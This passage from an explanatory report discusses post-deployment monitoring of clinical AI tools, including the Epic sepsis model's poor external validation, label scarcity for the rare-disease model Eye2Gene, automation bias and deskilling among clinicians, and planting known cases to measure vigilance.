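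One well-known failure in clinical use was a sepsis model that the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUC was 0.63, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

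Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a model's AUC may be low after deployment because the model transfers poorly to new hospitals, or because doctors acted on its warnings and prevented the outcomes it predicted. The second explanation applies only where doctors saw the scores, and the effect would have to be very large to account for the Michigan figures. By the formula above, a true sensitivity of 80% would appear as 33% only if treatment had prevented about 88% of the cases the model flagged.

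Running the model on a hospital's own past records before switching on the alerts is one of the simplest tests, and the one most likely to have caught this failure. The researchers did something close to this. Reweighting the company's data to match Michigan's patients would have revealed the problem only if recorded differences between patients had caused it, and a simulation would have required a correct guess about the cause. Testing on local records requires no such guess, although it still requires reliable labels for sepsis.

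A model may later fail for reasons that do not appear in any past record. The monitor on the nausea model could have raised an alarm in 2020 without anyone having simulated a pandemic, because it tracked actual outcomes. Labelling a random sample of cases can also reveal errors that nobody predicted, although rare errors take time to appear. If an error affects 1 in 1,000 patients and the example hospital checks 100 random X-rays a month, it has about a 70% chance of seeing the error at least once within a year.

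Clinicians may notice strange errors sooner. Participants in the AI Airlock supported a button for marking an output as wrong and adding a short comment, possibly with a link to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. Such reports help reveal new kinds of error but are a poor measure of how common those errors are, because busy staff will report only some of what they notice.

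### Rare diseases

Random sampling works badly when a disease is so rare that a hospital sees only a few cases a year. Eye2Gene's gene-prediction model, for example, chooses among 63 genes. If a clinic sees 50 patients with inherited retinal disease a year and more than 40% of their genetic tests are inconclusive, it will get fewer than 30 labels, which is less than one for every two genes. Results can also take a long time to arrive.

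The missing labels limit what even a large study could establish. If a model is right for 90% of patients with conclusive genetic tests, and those patients are 60% of the total, its accuracy across all patients could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The inconclusive cases may well be harder, since unusual features that make a genetic test inconclusive could also cause the model to make errors.

The formula from Han and colleagues shows how much data a strong guarantee would require. Suppose Eye2Gene listed several possible genes for each patient, and its developers wanted the list to include the correct one at least 90% of the time for every gene. With 63 genes and δ = 0.05, they would need at least 75 labelled patients per gene, or 4,725 in total. If 40% of genetic tests were inconclusive, they would have to test about 7,900 patients, even if every gene were equally common. For many genes, developers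 will have to accept a weaker guarantee or group similar genes together.

Eye2Gene is also a real example of a model whose correct answers can change over time. The MHRA workshop report notes that scientists are still discovering links between genes and these diseases. A patient whose test was inconclusive in 2024 might receive an answer in 2027, and a gene once thought responsible might turn out to be harmless. If clinics keep the scans and genetic data, developers can relabel past cases as knowledge improves and rerun the model. Pooling cases between countries would also help, provided clinics record the scanner and the version of the genetic test they used.

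Workshop participants agreed that developers should set up surveillance and choose its warning signs before such a tool goes into use. According to MHRA's case studies, surveillance cannot reliably trigger an update for patients without a conclusive genetic test. In those patients, a change in the scans or in the mix of predicted genes is a reason to investigate, but it cannot by itself show that the model is wrong.

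### When clinicians stop checking

Manufacturers often rely on clinicians to catch the system's mistakes, and testing the software alone cannot show whether they do. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main experiment. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. No real patients were at stake, so the effect may differ in a clinic.

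Over-reliance may be harder to avoid as systems improve, because clinicians see fewer mistakes to remind them to check. TORTUS's notes had a precision of 0.989 in real use, a figure the MHRA cites when discussing how trust can weaken human review. If about 1.1% of statements are wrong and errors occur independently, 28% of notes with 30 statements contain at least one error. A doctor reviewing a note with one error has to find it among 29 true statements at the end of a consultation. Clinicians consulted by the MHRA pointed out that their own notes cannot be guaranteed to be more than 99% accurate either, so a fair comparison would include the errors doctors make without AI and how serious each kind of error is.

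Hospitals cannot measure over-reliance by tracking how often clinicians agree with the software. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and radiologists correct every mistake, so they agree with it 900 times. A year later they agree 950 times in 1,000. The software may now be wrong only 50 times, with radiologists still correcting every error. Or it may still be wrong 100 times, with radiologists missing half of the errors, so that 50 patients receive a wrong result. The rise in trainees' agreement with the software in the FAMOS study is ambiguous for this reason.

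Other signs of attention have the same weakness. Workshop participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing each output and how often they give feedback, but MHRA notes that many things influence both. Review time may fall because clinicians are careless, or because they have learned where the important information is. El Arab and colleagues found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, among the failures reported in their 18 studies. Someone has to measure the rate of over-reliance before a workflow simulation can calculate the harm it causes.

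Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

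The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they have practised for years. But if the effect is real, it undermines a common safety plan, which is to switch off a faulty system and expect doctors to perform as well as they did before they had it. Monitoring the system would not reveal a decline in their unaided performance, because all the measurements would come from periods when the system was running.

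### Planting known cases

Hospitals could measure vigilance directly by planting cases with known answers in routine work. Airport security services do something similar with software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. For medical AI, this is best treated as a proposal. The example hospital could add ten old X-rays a month to the radiologists' list, all from patients with confirmed pneumonia and all with a false "no pneumonia" result from the detector. If radiologists found pneumonia in 84 of the 120 planted cases over a year, they would have caught 70% (95% interval about 62% to 78%).

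That figure alone does not measure over-reliance, because some of the X-rays may be difficult for anyone. The hospital could randomly assign half of the planted cases to be shown with the false result and half with no result. If radiologists found 90% of the pneumonias in the second group and 70% in the first, the false results would have caused the 20-point difference. With 60 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6 to 34 points, so a single hospital could detect a large effect but not a small one.

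A planted case could lead a radiologist to telephone a ward about a patient who does not exist, or could put a false report in a real patient's record. To prevent this, the software would have to intercept each report before anyone could act on it and tell the radiologist at once that the case was a test. Real patients also wait a little longer while radiologists read the planted X-rays. Staff who know that some results are deliberately wrong may check more carefully, which helps patients but makes their ordinary vigilance look better than it is. If managers use the scores to discipline individuals, radiologists may concentrate on recognising the tests, for example by looking for old dates or unfamiliar scanners.

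The hospital could avoid both false results and invented patients by hiding the detector's answer in a random sample of real cases until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. The radiologist could then see the answer and change the report. With labels for those cases, the hospital can count how often seeing the answer led radiologists to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct opinion. It can also track the radiologists' unaided accuracy from year to year, which would reveal a loss of skill like the one suspected in Poland. This procedure would slow the reading for the sampled patients. Urgent cases would probably have to be exempt, so the hospital would learn least about the readings in which hurried radiologists are most tempted to trust the detector.
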